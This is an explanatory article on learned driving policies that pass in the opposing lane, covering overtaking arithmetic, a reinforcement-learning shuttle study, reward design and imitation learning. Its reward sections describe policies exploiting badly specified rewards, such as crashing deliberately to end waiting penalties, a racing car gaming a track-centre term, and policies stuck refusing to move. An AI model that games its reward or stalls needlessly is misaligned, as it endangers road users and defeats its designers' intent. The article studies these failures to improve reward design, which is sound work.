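# Progress and caution in learned driving policies near oncoming traffic

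## Passing in the opposing lane, and how driving policies are trained

A learned driving policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what an automated car perceives to a manoeuvre, a path or a control command such as a steering angle. Engineers train these policies on recordings of human driving, on simulated driving with a numerical score, or on both, and most training schemes favour progress along the route. On a road with one lane in each direction, a car behind a slow tractor or a parked delivery van must either wait or pass in the opposing lane, where traffic travels towards it. Training that favours progress can make the policy more likely to pass.

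Lane intrusion means any partial or full entry into the opposing lane. *The Magnitude and Severity of Passing Accidents on Two-Lane Rural Roads*, an American road-safety summary, attributes the danger of passing largely to the passing vehicle's presence in that lane. How long the car stays there and how much of the lane it occupies depend on why it entered.

### Ways into the opposing lane

Overtaking a moving vehicle is the longest of the common intrusions into the opposing lane. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides it into moving to the passing lane, passing the vehicle ahead and returning to the original lane. Because the vehicle ahead keeps moving, the car has to drive faster than it while in the opposing lane.

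Passing a stationary obstacle is shorter and slower than overtaking a moving vehicle, often needs only part of the opposing lane, and is routine in town driving. But the obstacle may start to move, and there may be people around it. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on improving driving models and their training data together, includes an annotated scene in which a heavy vehicle, traffic cones and two workers occupy the right side of the road. The recommended behaviour is to pass only if the opposite side is clear and the workers stay out of the passing path, and otherwise to wait. If the heavy vehicle pulls out as the car draws level, it narrows the passing space from one side, while an oncoming road user may block the other. In another scene, an oncoming vehicle may have its own obstruction to get round, so both vehicles could need the central gap at once.

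Vehicles turn wide mostly because of their length. The rear wheels of a bus or long truck follow a tighter line than the front wheels, so on a sharp corner the driver swings out first, sometimes across the centre line. A car has less need to turn wide, but it can also drift across the line if it enters a bend too fast. Even a car that stays in its own lane can meet other vehicles that intrude into it. The test cases in *Text2Scenario* (2025), a method for generating driving tests from written descriptions, include an oncoming vehicle that enters the car's lane on a bend because of an obstacle. The car must then brake or move towards the edge of the road.

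### The arithmetic of a pass

The time an overtake takes depends on how much ground the car must gain and how much faster it is than the vehicle it passes:

$$t = \frac{g_1 + L_{\text{truck}} + L_{\text{car}} + g_2}{v_{\text{car}} - v_{\text{truck}}}$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gaps before and after the pass, and $L$ is vehicle length. A 5 m car at 90 km/h passing a 16 m truck at 70 km/h, with 20 m gaps, must gain 61 m. At a speed difference of 20 km/h (5.6 m/s), that takes about 11 seconds. An oncoming vehicle at 90 km/h closes on the car at 50 m/s, so together they cover about 550 m of road during the pass.

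Passing near oncoming traffic leaves little margin for error because the denominator, the difference between the car's speed and the truck's, is small. If the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the truck at 75 km/h instead of 70, the pass takes over three seconds longer and needs about 180 m more clear road.

A car that stops behind a parked van before passing it can spend nearly twice as long in the opposing lane as one that keeps moving. If the bypass is 25 m long, a car travelling at a steady 30 km/h takes 3 seconds, while one that pulls away from a stop at 1.5 m/s² takes 5.8 seconds.

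| Manoeuvre | Time | Car covers | Oncoming vehicle covers | Road used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a truck at 70 km/h | 11.0 s | 275 m | 275 m | 550 m |
| The same with the truck at 75 km/h | 14.6 s | 366 m | 366 m | 730 m |
| Bypassing a van, rolling at 30 km/h | 3.0 s | 25 m | 42 m | 67 m |
| Bypassing a van, starting from rest | 5.8 s | 25 m | 80 m | 105 m |

Real drivers leave somewhat less room when overtaking than the worked example assumes. For *Evaluation of Passing Process on Two-Lane Rural Highways in Spain*, Llorca and García (2011) filmed 234 passes near Valencia with six cameras on a raised platform and reconstructed 58 of them in full. On average the passing car traveled at 92 km/h and the passed vehicle at 69 km/h, close to the worked example, but the drivers left gaps of only 12 or 13 m. They spent a mean of 8.95 seconds in the opposing lane when passing a truck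 and 6.36 seconds when passing a car. When an oncoming vehicle was near enough to matter, they returned to their lane a mean of 3.4 seconds before meeting it. The slower vehicle often sped up during the pass, by as much as 15 km/h, although the formula assumes that it holds its speed.

How far ahead the driver needs to see depends heavily on whether they can still abort the pass. American engineers use two standards, which NCHRP's *Passing Sight Distance Criteria* (2008), a report from the US highway research programme, compares. At 90 km/h, the standard for designing roads required 615 m of visible road, while the standard for marking no-passing zones required 280 m. The longer distance suits a driver who will abort a pass only very early on, while the shorter one suits a driver who stays ready to abort up to the "critical position", the point at which finishing the pass starts to need less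 clear road than dropping back.

The worked example shows roughly where the shorter figure could come from. The car's front bumper draws level with the truck's after the car has gained 36 of the 61 m. Gaining the last 25 m takes 4.5 seconds, during which the gap to the oncoming vehicle shrinks by 225 m, and one second's clearance adds another 50 m. TxDOT's *Passing Sight Distance*, part of the Texas road design manual, puts the critical position earlier, about 40 per cent of the way through the pass, and allows the driver one second to decide to abort. It is disputed whether the shorter standard is safe enough. *Passing Sight Distance on Rural Two-Lane Highways* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, questions whether current American practice is adequate and recommends exceeding the minimum distances.

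This means that being able to abort reduces the visible road an automated car needs by some 300 m. The car also has to keep reassessing whether to continue, and past the critical position the cautious choice is to finish the pass. *A Real-time Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Planner for Autonomous Vehicles with Semantic Graph Optimization* (2025) likewise states that borrowing the opposite lane safely requires passing quickly and leaving it. Slowing down, which is usually safe, may be the wrong choice in the middle of an overtake.

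### How a policy learns to pass

Malayjerdi, Alcan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Based High-Level Decision Making for Abortable Overtaking in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a policy for exactly this manoeuvre, and their system is small enough to show all the parts. It drives an automated shuttle at Tallinn University of Technology. At each step the policy receives a state: the shuttle's own speed and lateral position, and the positions and speeds of the other vehicles. It returns one of three actions, which are to follow, to overtake or to abort. (On a real road the state is never complete, since the truck ahead may hide the one vehicle that matters.)

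The team used reinforcement learning, training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At every step, the shuttle received a progress reward that grew as it got nearer to its goal. Finishing in the correct lane added a large bonus, a crash brought a huge penalty, and frequent lane changes brought a small one. Because the shuttle approaches its goal more slowly behind a slow car, every second of following earns a smaller progress reward than a clean pass would have.

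The policy's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the whole drive, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The return is $G$, the reward for the current step is $r_0$, the reward for the next step is $r_1$, and so on. The return from a decision can vary with what other drivers do, so training searches for the policy with the highest average return. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it were 0.95 per second, a reward or penalty 11 seconds away, at the end of the truck overtake, would count for 57 per cent of its full value. A collision late in the pass and the bonus for completing it therefore both weigh less in the decision to pull out than they would if they were imminent.

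To find a good policy, Malayjerdi and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return the car can expect from each available action if it drives as well as it can afterward. These estimates are poor at first. As the simulator runs an encounter, the system stores the state, action, reward and next state at each step. It then draws stored steps at random and compares the network's estimate for each with a better-informed target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The system adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. A second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the value of the next state so that the target does not change with every adjustment.

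After training, the shuttle takes whichever action has the highest estimate. When an oncoming car is far off, that action is overtaking, so the shuttle pulls out. As the car approaches, the estimate for overtaking falls below the one for aborting, and the shuttle returns to its lane. The minimum gap it accepts depends on the sizes of the rewards, through the crash-risk calculation in the next section, and on the encounters the simulator happened to generate, rather than on a rule someone wrote.

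Imitation learning trains a policy without a reward, using recordings of human driving to teach it to reproduce what the driver did in each situation. For the truck overtake, the training data would include many recorded approaches, some ending in a pass and some in waiting, and training would penalise the policy for departing from the recorded path. The method needs no simulated crashes, and no one has to decide how heavily to penalise a collision. But the gaps the policy learns to accept depend on the drivers in the recordings, which contain few examples of rare behaviour. None of the 58 passes that Llorca and García reconstructed ended in an abort, so a policy trained only on those passes would have no example of one.

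Li and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can in principle find driving strategies that outperform human ones, because it optimises the long-term result instead of copying behaviour. It can also find strategies that exploit a badly chosen reward.

### Where the learned part sits

The shuttle's policy chooses whether to follow, overtake or abort, but does not steer directly. It replaces one block in OpenPlanner, an open-source planning system that generates candidate paths, discards those that would hit something and follows the best of the rest. The policy's choice sets OpenPlanner's parameters, such as speed, following distance and which candidate path to take.

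An earlier system from some of the same researchers had no learned part. In *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving*, Palatti, Aksjonov and colleagues (2021) used a finite state machine to choose the manoeuvre, with fixed rules for switching between lane keeping, following, overtaking and aborting. For each mode, the planner worked out which points on the road were both safe and reachable, picked the one nearest its target, and computed a drivable path there that kept intrusion into the next lane small. Palatti and colleagues concede that the rules for starting and aborting an overtake are the hard part, since they depend on sensor limits, measurement errors and estimates of risk. They also assumed that the car detects other traffic within 20 m. Vehicles closing at 50 m/s cover that distance in 0.4 seconds, so the published set-up is weak evidence of how the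 planner would perform on fast rural roads.

Using a learned policy for that hard part helped considerably in simulation. Over 3,000 test encounters, the shuttle's policy completed 92.2 per cent of its overtakes, against 52.7 per cent for OpenPlanner alone, and its successful passes were slightly faster (27.9 seconds against 28.6). Oncoming vehicles were involved in 17.4 per cent of the learned policy's crashes, compared with 83.5 per cent of OpenPlanner's. If every unsuccessful run was a crash, that means about 40 collisions with oncoming vehicles instead of nearly 1,200. The learned policy's other crashes were mostly with the vehicle being overtaken, plausibly because a shuttle that aborts a pass has to squeeze back in behind it.

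The other vehicles in these encounters moved very slowly, at 1 to 3 m/s, and the policy still failed about one time in thirteen. That failure rate does not "guarantee" safety, as the paper's discussion puts it. The trials on the real shuttle suggest that higher speeds make the task harder. With an oncoming car at 10 km/h, the shuttle aborted with 20 m between the two. With the car at 20 km/h, the distance fell to 8.1 m, which the car alone covers in about a second and a half.

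A fully learned planner produces the path itself, or the steering and acceleration. According to Li and colleagues, a small menu of manoeuvres is easy to interpret and to connect to a conventional planner, but it is coarse, and abrupt switches between manoeuvres can make the ride jerky. They describe continuous commands as giving finer control but being harder to train and less stable in execution. Continuous commands are also harder to inspect. Malayjerdi and colleagues could draw a map showing which of the three actions their policy picks for each arrangement of vehicles, and an expert could look for bad decisions on it. With a planner that outputs a stream of steering commands, there may be no single moment when the decision to overtake is made, and so no obvious point at which to check whether the gap was big enough.

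### Accepting a bad gap, and stalling

A policy that passes in the opposing lane can fail by accepting an unsafe gap. It may pull out with too little clear road or continue a pass it should have aborted, and at a closing speed of 50 m/s it has little time to correct either mistake.

A driving policy can also stall, either by waiting when it could safely proceed or by stopping partway through a manoeuvre. Waiting behind a parked van is harmless for a few seconds, but a car that never goes blocks the road and may tempt the drivers behind to pass both it and the van. Stopping partway is worse. If the car halts beside the van with its nose in the opposing lane, an exposure that should have lasted 3 seconds has no fixed end, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h gets 14 m closer every second.

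The obvious remedies for one failure tend to worsen the other. A heavier penalty for being in the opposing lane discourages the car from taking bad gaps, but also good ones, and if it makes the car brake as soon as it becomes uncertain, it can cause the halt beside the van. Outside checks such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of formulas for minimum safe distances, involve the same trade-off when their worst-case assumptions are strict. A larger reward for progress gets the car moving again but also makes it accept smaller gaps.

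## How a reward for progress sets the crash risk a policy accepts

A few lines of algebra are enough to work out, from the sizes of the rewards, how much crash risk a policy accepts.

### The acceptable crash probability

Suppose the car is behind a slow truck and can either follow it or pass. Following brings a return of $G_{\text{follow}}$, a successful pass brings $G_{\text{pass}}$, and a pass that ends in a crash brings $G_{\text{crash}}$. If the chance of a crash is $p$, the average return from passing is $(1-p)\,G_{\text{pass}} + p\,G_{\text{crash}}$. A policy that maximises its average return passes when this exceeds $G_{\text{follow}}$, which happens when

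$$p < p^* = \frac{G_{\text{pass}} - G_{\text{follow}}}{G_{\text{pass}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

The threshold $p^*$ is the highest crash probability the policy accepts when deciding whether to pass. It equals the reward the car gains by passing successfully instead of following, divided by the difference in reward between a successful pass and a crash.

Suppose a policy earns 1 point per second at 90 km/h, proportionally less at lower speeds, and loses 50 points for a crash. Over the next 40 seconds, ignoring discounting, following a truck at 60 km/h returns 26.7 points. A successful pass returns 36, because the car loses about 4 points while it waits for a gap and accelerates. A crash after five seconds, with 4 points already collected, returns −46.

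$$p^* = \frac{36 - 26.7}{36 - (-46)} = \frac{9.3}{82} \approx 0.11$$

The policy therefore pulls out whenever it estimates the chance of a crash at less than 11 per cent, for a gain of about 230 m of road. It will crash in fewer than 11 per cent of its passes, because 11 per cent is the limit for any single pass and many gaps are much safer. But the reward does not discourage it from taking a gap with a 10 per cent risk.

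Even with no crash penalty, the acceptable crash probability would be 29 per cent rather than 100, because a crash ends the drive and any further progress. Once the penalty is large, a tenfold increase cuts the acceptable probability to about a tenth.

| Crash penalty | Acceptable crash probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 93 million | 1 in 10 million |

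### What a very large penalty does to learning

Ordinary road-safety economics sets a stricter limit on the risk of a single pass than one in ten million. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest expressing every outcome of a drive in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. The pass in the example saves about 14 seconds. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, that is 8 cents, which would justify a risk of one death in about 150 million passes.

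A policy can hardly learn from a penalty of 93 million. At the limit, one pass in ten million ends in a crash, and that single crash outweighs everything else the policy has experienced. Estimating the average return of such a pass to within about one point would take about 870 million simulated runs. Rounding is also a problem, because neural networks commonly store numbers in 32 bits. Near 93 million, the values this format can represent are 8 apart, so the whole gain from passing is about one rounding step.

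A common way to keep training stable is to cap the error that the network learns from at each step. *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2018), an early study that included overtaking, limited this error to between −1 and 1. An outcome 93 million points worse than expected then changes the network no more than one 2 points worse. If a step carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash that the network cannot foresee, the network's estimate of that step's value settles only about 0.01 below what it would be without the crash risk, however large the penalty. A designer may therefore set a severe crash penalty and still get a policy that behaves as if the penalty were small.

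### Crashing to end a wait, and refusing to move

Many rewards also include a small penalty at every time step to encourage the car to finish quickly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes how, if a car waits long enough behind a stationary obstacle blocking its lane, these penalties can add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

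If waiting costs 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, waiting for ever costs

$$0.1 + 0.1(0.99) + 0.1(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = 10$$

A crash ends the drive and stops the penalties. If the collision penalty is below 10, driving straight into the parked van earns a higher return than waiting forever. In the formula, $G_{\text{follow}}$ (here the return from waiting) is then below $G_{\text{crash}}$, so $p^*$ is greater than 1 and no pass is too dangerous to attempt.

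At least one research team published a reward with this flaw. It is one of those that Knox and colleagues reconstructed, and it was for driving through a roundabout in simulation. It subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a crash. The car chooses an action only every 0.4 seconds, and the discount of 0.99 applies at the same interval, so waiting for ever costs 40. A wait of just 12 seconds, with nothing to gain at the end of it, already costs more than a collision. (The reward also pays for speed, so a car with a clear way past the obstacle would do much better by driving on.)

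Making the crash penalty larger than the penalty for waiting removes the incentive to crash deliberately, but the car may still take dangerous gaps. If the total penalty is 10 for waiting for ever, 50 for a crash and almost nothing for a successful bypass, the policy accepts a crash chance of up to 20 per cent. The longer the expected wait, the higher the crash chance it accepts. The incentive to take an unsafe gap is therefore strongest in steady oncoming traffic, where a safe gap may be minutes away. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) attributes the failure to safety terms that penalise only the collision and not the risk of the actions leading up to it. Risk-field rewards are meant to penalise that earlier risk as well.

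A heavy collision penalty can also teach a policy not to move. Early in training the policy drives badly. If 30 per cent of its passes end in a crash, passing has an average return of 11.4 in the worked example, against 26.7 for following, so the policy correctly learns to follow. It then stops passing and gets no more practice at it. If it also crashes often enough while following, standing still becomes the best choice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this as an objection to demanding human-level safety from a reward, and describe the policy as stuck in a "conservative local optimum of not moving".

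Hoel and colleagues saw a mild version of this on a simulated motorway. After 100,000 training steps, one of their policies avoided every crash by never changing lane, but it often got stuck behind slower vehicles. By around 600,000 steps, it had learned to change lane when useful. It probably helped that the penalty for a crash was only 10 and that training made the policy choose actions at random at least a tenth of the time, so it kept experiencing lane changes it would not have chosen.

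Designers can also penalise standing still directly, but this brings back the blocked-lane problem. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling, a base penalty of 5 for a collision, and another 5 for ending the drive. If the idling penalty applies at every step, three idle steps add up to a penalty of 10.5, compared with 10 for a basic collision that ends the drive.

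### The crash rates that published rewards would accept

Knox and colleagues examined how common such flaws are. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for automated driving, including every one they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail, mostly with help from the original researchers. They then applied eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

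| Check | What can be wrong | Result for driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving as well as for the outcome | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards, none of them with a stated safety guarantee among the 8 studied closely |
| Order of preference | A drive that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
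| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crash risk than people would | All 9 |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour earns extra reward | One subtle case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something important, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same harm | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
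| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the time step or discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, they compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash the higher score, usually because half a journey's progress earned far more than the collision penalty took away. In the original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress earned 1 point, and they reconstructed that a crash with total damage subtracted 0.00002 points.

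The third check calculates the acceptable crash probability in the same way, but compares driving with staying parked. (Knox and colleagues use $p$ for the chance of success, so the crash probability is $1 - p$.) For example, one reward for crossing an intersection gave 1 point for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 per step. Knox and colleagues estimated returns of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time ran out and −10.1 for a crash. The acceptable crash probability is therefore 1.8/10.9, or 16.5 per cent. Since each crossing is about 20 m long, a policy that maximised this reward would drive even if it crashed every 0.11 km.

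Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy would accept a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared this with police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, and multiplied the crash risk by 37 to represent a legally drunk driver of that age. That driver would crash about once in 2,000 km, which implies about once in 75,000 km for a sober one.

These figures overstate how much risk the same rewards would accept in an overtake. A parked car earns nothing, but a car following a truck still makes progress, so it has less to gain by taking a risk. In the worked example, replacing the return for following with zero raises the acceptable crash probability from 11 to 44 per cent. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some route lengths and speeds, and they left out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing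 game, where crashing matters less. Still, the strictest reward misses the drunk-driver standard by a factor of 2,000, which these assumptions seem unlikely to explain.

A penalty for being in the opposing lane does not necessarily help. One reward in the survey subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for every tenth of a second spent overlapping the opposing lane, so one second there is penalized ten times as heavily as a collision. This gives a policy a strong incentive to wait behind a parked van indefinitely. If the car is already in the opposing lane and needs two more seconds to get back, crashing immediately can score better than finishing the manoeuvre.

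More recent rewards have similar problems. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for leaving the road. On those terms alone, a car caught mid-pass scores higher by hitting the oncoming vehicle than by swerving onto the verge. The arrival bonus makes the policy more careful when overtaking a moving truck, because the car would arrive without overtaking and a crash would forfeit the 25 points. If a successful pass is worth one extra point, the policy accepts a crash probability of up to about 3 per cent. Behind a van that never moves, waiting also forfeits the bonus, so the limit rises to 71 per cent.

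Small fixed penalties were still in use in October 2026. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch scores −5 if the car collides or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area. Any other stretch scores the sum of 32 progress rewards, which comes to about 27 if each step at full speed earns 1. A policy that maximised this score over one stretch would accept up to a 28 per cent chance of crashing to drive at full speed instead of two-thirds speed. The method applies further penalties separately during training, so the trained policy may be considerably more careful than this suggests.

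### Why a lenient reward does not always lead to crashes

The overtaking experiment by Hoel and colleagues shows that a policy can drive safely even though its reward allows a great deal of risk. They simulated a 16.5 m truck and trailer travelling at 90 km/h, with a slower vehicle 50 m ahead and two oncoming vehicles between 300 and 1,100 m away. They trained a deep Q-network like the one described earlier for the Tallinn shuttle. Each second, the network received a reward of up to 1 for the distance covered. Colliding with another vehicle or coming within a car's length of one reduced the reward by 10, and each lane change reduced it by 1.

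The team trained the policy as though each drive would never end. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, driving at full speed then earns 100 points in total, and following a vehicle at 72 km/h earns 80. A pass loses 2 points for lane changes, so the acceptable crash probability is 18/108, or about one in six.

The trained policies overtook the slower vehicle in every test drive and never crashed. The policy that controlled only lane changes was 6 per cent faster than a truck that stayed behind the slower vehicle, and the policy that also controlled speed was 11 per cent faster.

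The likely explanation is that the alternative to passing now was to pass a little later. With only two oncoming vehicles, the opposing lane would be empty within about half a minute. The truck loses about 3 points by following for 15 more seconds, which lowers the acceptable crash probability to about 3 per cent, and a policy that predicts a completely safe gap soon gains little by risking a crash. The one-in-six figure would apply on a road where no such gap was coming.

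The perfect score is also limited evidence of safety. Each evaluation covered 1,000 drives, and a policy that crashes on average in three drives per thousand has about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a collision. The simulator also gave the policy the exact position and speed of the surrounding vehicles. Hoel and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way can handle only the kinds of situation it meets in simulation.

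How often a policy crashes depends on the network as well as the reward. On the simulated motorway, a simpler network trained with the same reward crashed in 14 per cent of test drives when it controlled both speed and lane changes. A network that estimates the returns inaccurately can take a gap that the reward would not justify.

### Whether better weights would be enough

A designer could reply that the numbers in all these examples were just badly chosen. The formula can also be used to calculate the penalty that produces an acceptable crash probability, and Knox and colleagues argue that a reward can safely include minor concerns such as fuel as long as each has the right weight. They also suggest two ways to keep policies from learning to stand still. Training could begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, or it could begin with a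 policy that already drives well.

This reply is right about the worst mistakes. Checking whether a reward scores a crash above staying parked takes a few minutes, and seven of the nine rewards would have failed that check.

Choosing the weights well is hard. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no weights to prioritize safety. Some switched between rewards depending on the situation, which requires more rules as traffic gets more complicated. Others set weights by hand, with little to guide them, or estimated them from recordings of expert drivers, which takes a lot of computing power and varied data. One paper ranked the objectives in strict order of priority instead of weighting them.

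The review also notes that the best weights may differ between manoeuvres. In the worked example, the same crash penalty of 50 makes the acceptable crash probability 0.5 per cent behind a truck at 80 km/h, 11 per cent behind a truck at 60 km/h, and 44 per cent behind a van that blocks the lane for the whole 40 seconds. Some variation is reasonable, since a longer delay is worse. But a designer who tuned the penalty on the 80 km/h truck might be satisfied with the result and never find out how much crash risk it made acceptable behind the van.

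A fixed penalty also ignores severity, so scraping a parked van counts the same as hitting an oncoming car head-on. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. This is an improvement, but it uses only the car's own speed. At 90 km/h, hitting a stationary van would bring the same penalty as hitting a car coming the other way at 90 km/h.

Designers who tune a reward by trial and error can easily miss these gaps, because they judge the reward by how the policy behaves in the situations they test. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a reward written for certain situations can produce unwanted behaviour in new ones. They propose that the system treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and plan cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover.

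Testing a reward in difficult situations helps, though the situations that reveal its faults may not look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that picks the situations most likely to expose a fault in the reward. In one of them, the automated car crashed on a fairly empty road with two human-driven vehicles. In experiments with a simulated designer, the method led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by apparent difficulty.

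Designers can also test a reward against people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward match a person's own, and cautions that the measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. This is a serious limitation for overtaking, because a person would have to say whether they prefer a slow drive or a faster one with a one-in-ten-million chance of a head-on collision, and few people have a reliable sense of how that risk differs from one in a million.

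Even with perfectly chosen reward weights, a policy may not learn the intended behavior. Increasing the crash penalty gradually can keep the policy from learning to always wait early in training, but by the end it must still distinguish a gap with a one-in-a-million crash risk from one that is ten times safer. It can do so only if the simulator produces enough of these rare crashes, and at realistic rates. Constrained learning at least lets the designer set a risk limit directly instead of converting it into a penalty.

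## What policies learn from human driving and from benchmark scores

With imitation learning, the designer does not have to choose a crash penalty, but the trained policy still trades progress against crash risk. How it balances the two depends on what the recorded drivers did and on how training measures error.

### How path error weighs a crash

Many imitation policies learn by reducing average path error. The policy predicts where the car will be at, for example, eight moments over the next four seconds, and training compares those points with where the human driver went:

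$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(|\hat{x}_i - x_i| + |\hat{y}_i - y_i|\right)$$

The predicted positions are $(\hat{x}_i, \hat{y}_i)$ and the recorded positions are $(x_i, y_i)$. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), the companion to a driving benchmark, describes several planners that train on an error of this type.

A path 1 m from the human's has an error of 1, whether it is closer to oncoming traffic or to the kerb. If the human squeezed past an oncoming car and the policy would have slowed to let it through, trailing the recorded position by 4 m on average, the error is 4. Training then penalises the cautious plan four times as heavily as a plan that drifts 1 m into the oncoming car's path.

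The same error also determines whether the policy passes. Suppose that in situations the policy cannot tell apart, a share $q$ of drivers passed and the rest waited, and that the two paths lie a distance $d$ apart. Predicting a pass gives an average error of $(1-q)d$, and predicting a wait gives $qd$. The average error is therefore lowest if the policy passes whenever more than half the drivers did. This calculation does not include the chance of a crash, so the acceptable crash probability is whatever most drivers accepted. If training squares the errors instead, the best prediction is the average of the recorded paths. When 40 per cent of drivers moved 3.5 m to the left and the rest did not, that average is 1.4 m to the left, which is neither a pass nor a wait.

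Human judgement is a reasonable standard to copy, since even teenage drivers crash far less often than the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined would allow. But recordings of human driving contain very little about failure. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a data set and benchmark with 1,282 hours of driving from four cities. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 38,000 km. At the crash rate in the comparison above, a sober teenager would be expected to have about half a crash of any kind over that distance. And if drivers regularly accept gaps with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, then on average 9,999 of every 10,000 recordings of those passes show no collision.

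A policy can achieve a low path error without seeing other traffic. *NAVSIM* (2024), the benchmark paper, describes how a network that received only the car's own motion matched the best published path errors on nuScenes. About three-quarters of the scenes in this widely used data set involve simple straight driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, calls forecasting the human's path and driving the car "fundamentally misaligned" tasks.

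Small mistakes also take an imitator into positions that the human drivers rarely occupied. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) tested this by starting policies up to 2 m to either side of where the human had driven, with computer-generated camera images of the new view. Latent TransFuser (LTF), an established policy that learns from human driving, scored 99.1 out of 100 for keeping to the correct direction of travel and 96.2 for avoiding collisions in the original recorded scenes, but 84.2 and 77.7 from the displaced starts. The computer-generated images probably did not cause the drop, since LTF's overall score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0 when it saw such images of the original scenes, and then to 44.2 from the displaced starts.

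### Why an imitator can stay stopped

Learning from human driving can also produce a car that will not move. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) called this the "inertia problem" in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A car that is stationary in one frame of a recording is usually still stationary in the next, because it is at a red light or in a queue. If it waits for 30 seconds and the data set stores ten frames a second, the recording contains 300 frames of standing still and perhaps five of starting to pull away. A policy that uses only the car's speed and predicts "stay" is right in 300 of those 305 frames.

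A policy trained to imitate human driving may correctly stop behind a parked van for an oncoming car, then stay stopped after the road clears because it has learned to associate its own low speed with waiting. A policy can stall this way even without a safety rule or crash penalty.

Hiding the car's speed from the policy might reduce this problem, but it also removes useful information. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that access to more information can make an imitator drive worse. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) also finds the problem mainly in models that observe variables such as speed or previous commands. However, *NAVSIM* reports that TransFuser, a close relative of LTF, scored 1.5 to 2.6 points lower without speed and acceleration as inputs.

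*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that researchers should study standstills and collisions together, because a method that speeds the car up to overcome inertia can cause crashes. Its method is meant to find the inputs that cause the driver's actions and train the policy on those. De Haan and colleagues instead find these inputs by letting the policy act or by asking an expert what to do. For a pass in the opposing lane, letting the policy act is practical only in simulation.

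### The puddle and the opposing lane

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice-president of AI, argued in 2025 that cars should learn this kind of trade-off from people. In his example, quoted by the blogger qwagrox, a car must either drive through a large puddle or enter the oncoming lane. Elluswamy grants that entering the lane is usually dangerous, but says that in this case visibility is good enough to know that no car is coming, and the puddle is big enough to be worth avoiding. He argues that this trade-off is hard to express in traditional programming but straightforward for a person looking at the scene. According to Teslarati, he described self-driving cars as "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and said that training on human data gives them values aligned with people's.

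The trade-off is hard to write down. A designer would have to set a penalty for driving through a puddle, which depends on its depth, the car's speed and whether anyone is standing beside the puddle, and then weigh that penalty against time in the opposing lane. A hand-picked penalty may also suit one situation but not the next, as the fixed crash penalty did in the previous section.

qwagrox objects that a network may learn only that drivers steer around large dark reflective patches, and would then swerve around a sheet of black plastic. When such a network does make a mistake, engineers struggle to find out why, which makes its safety hard to verify. These are arguments and not tests of Tesla's system. They have some experimental support, since de Haan and colleagues observed this type of confusion in realistic driving settings, but that does not tell us how often a network trained on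 a far larger amount of driving would make the error.

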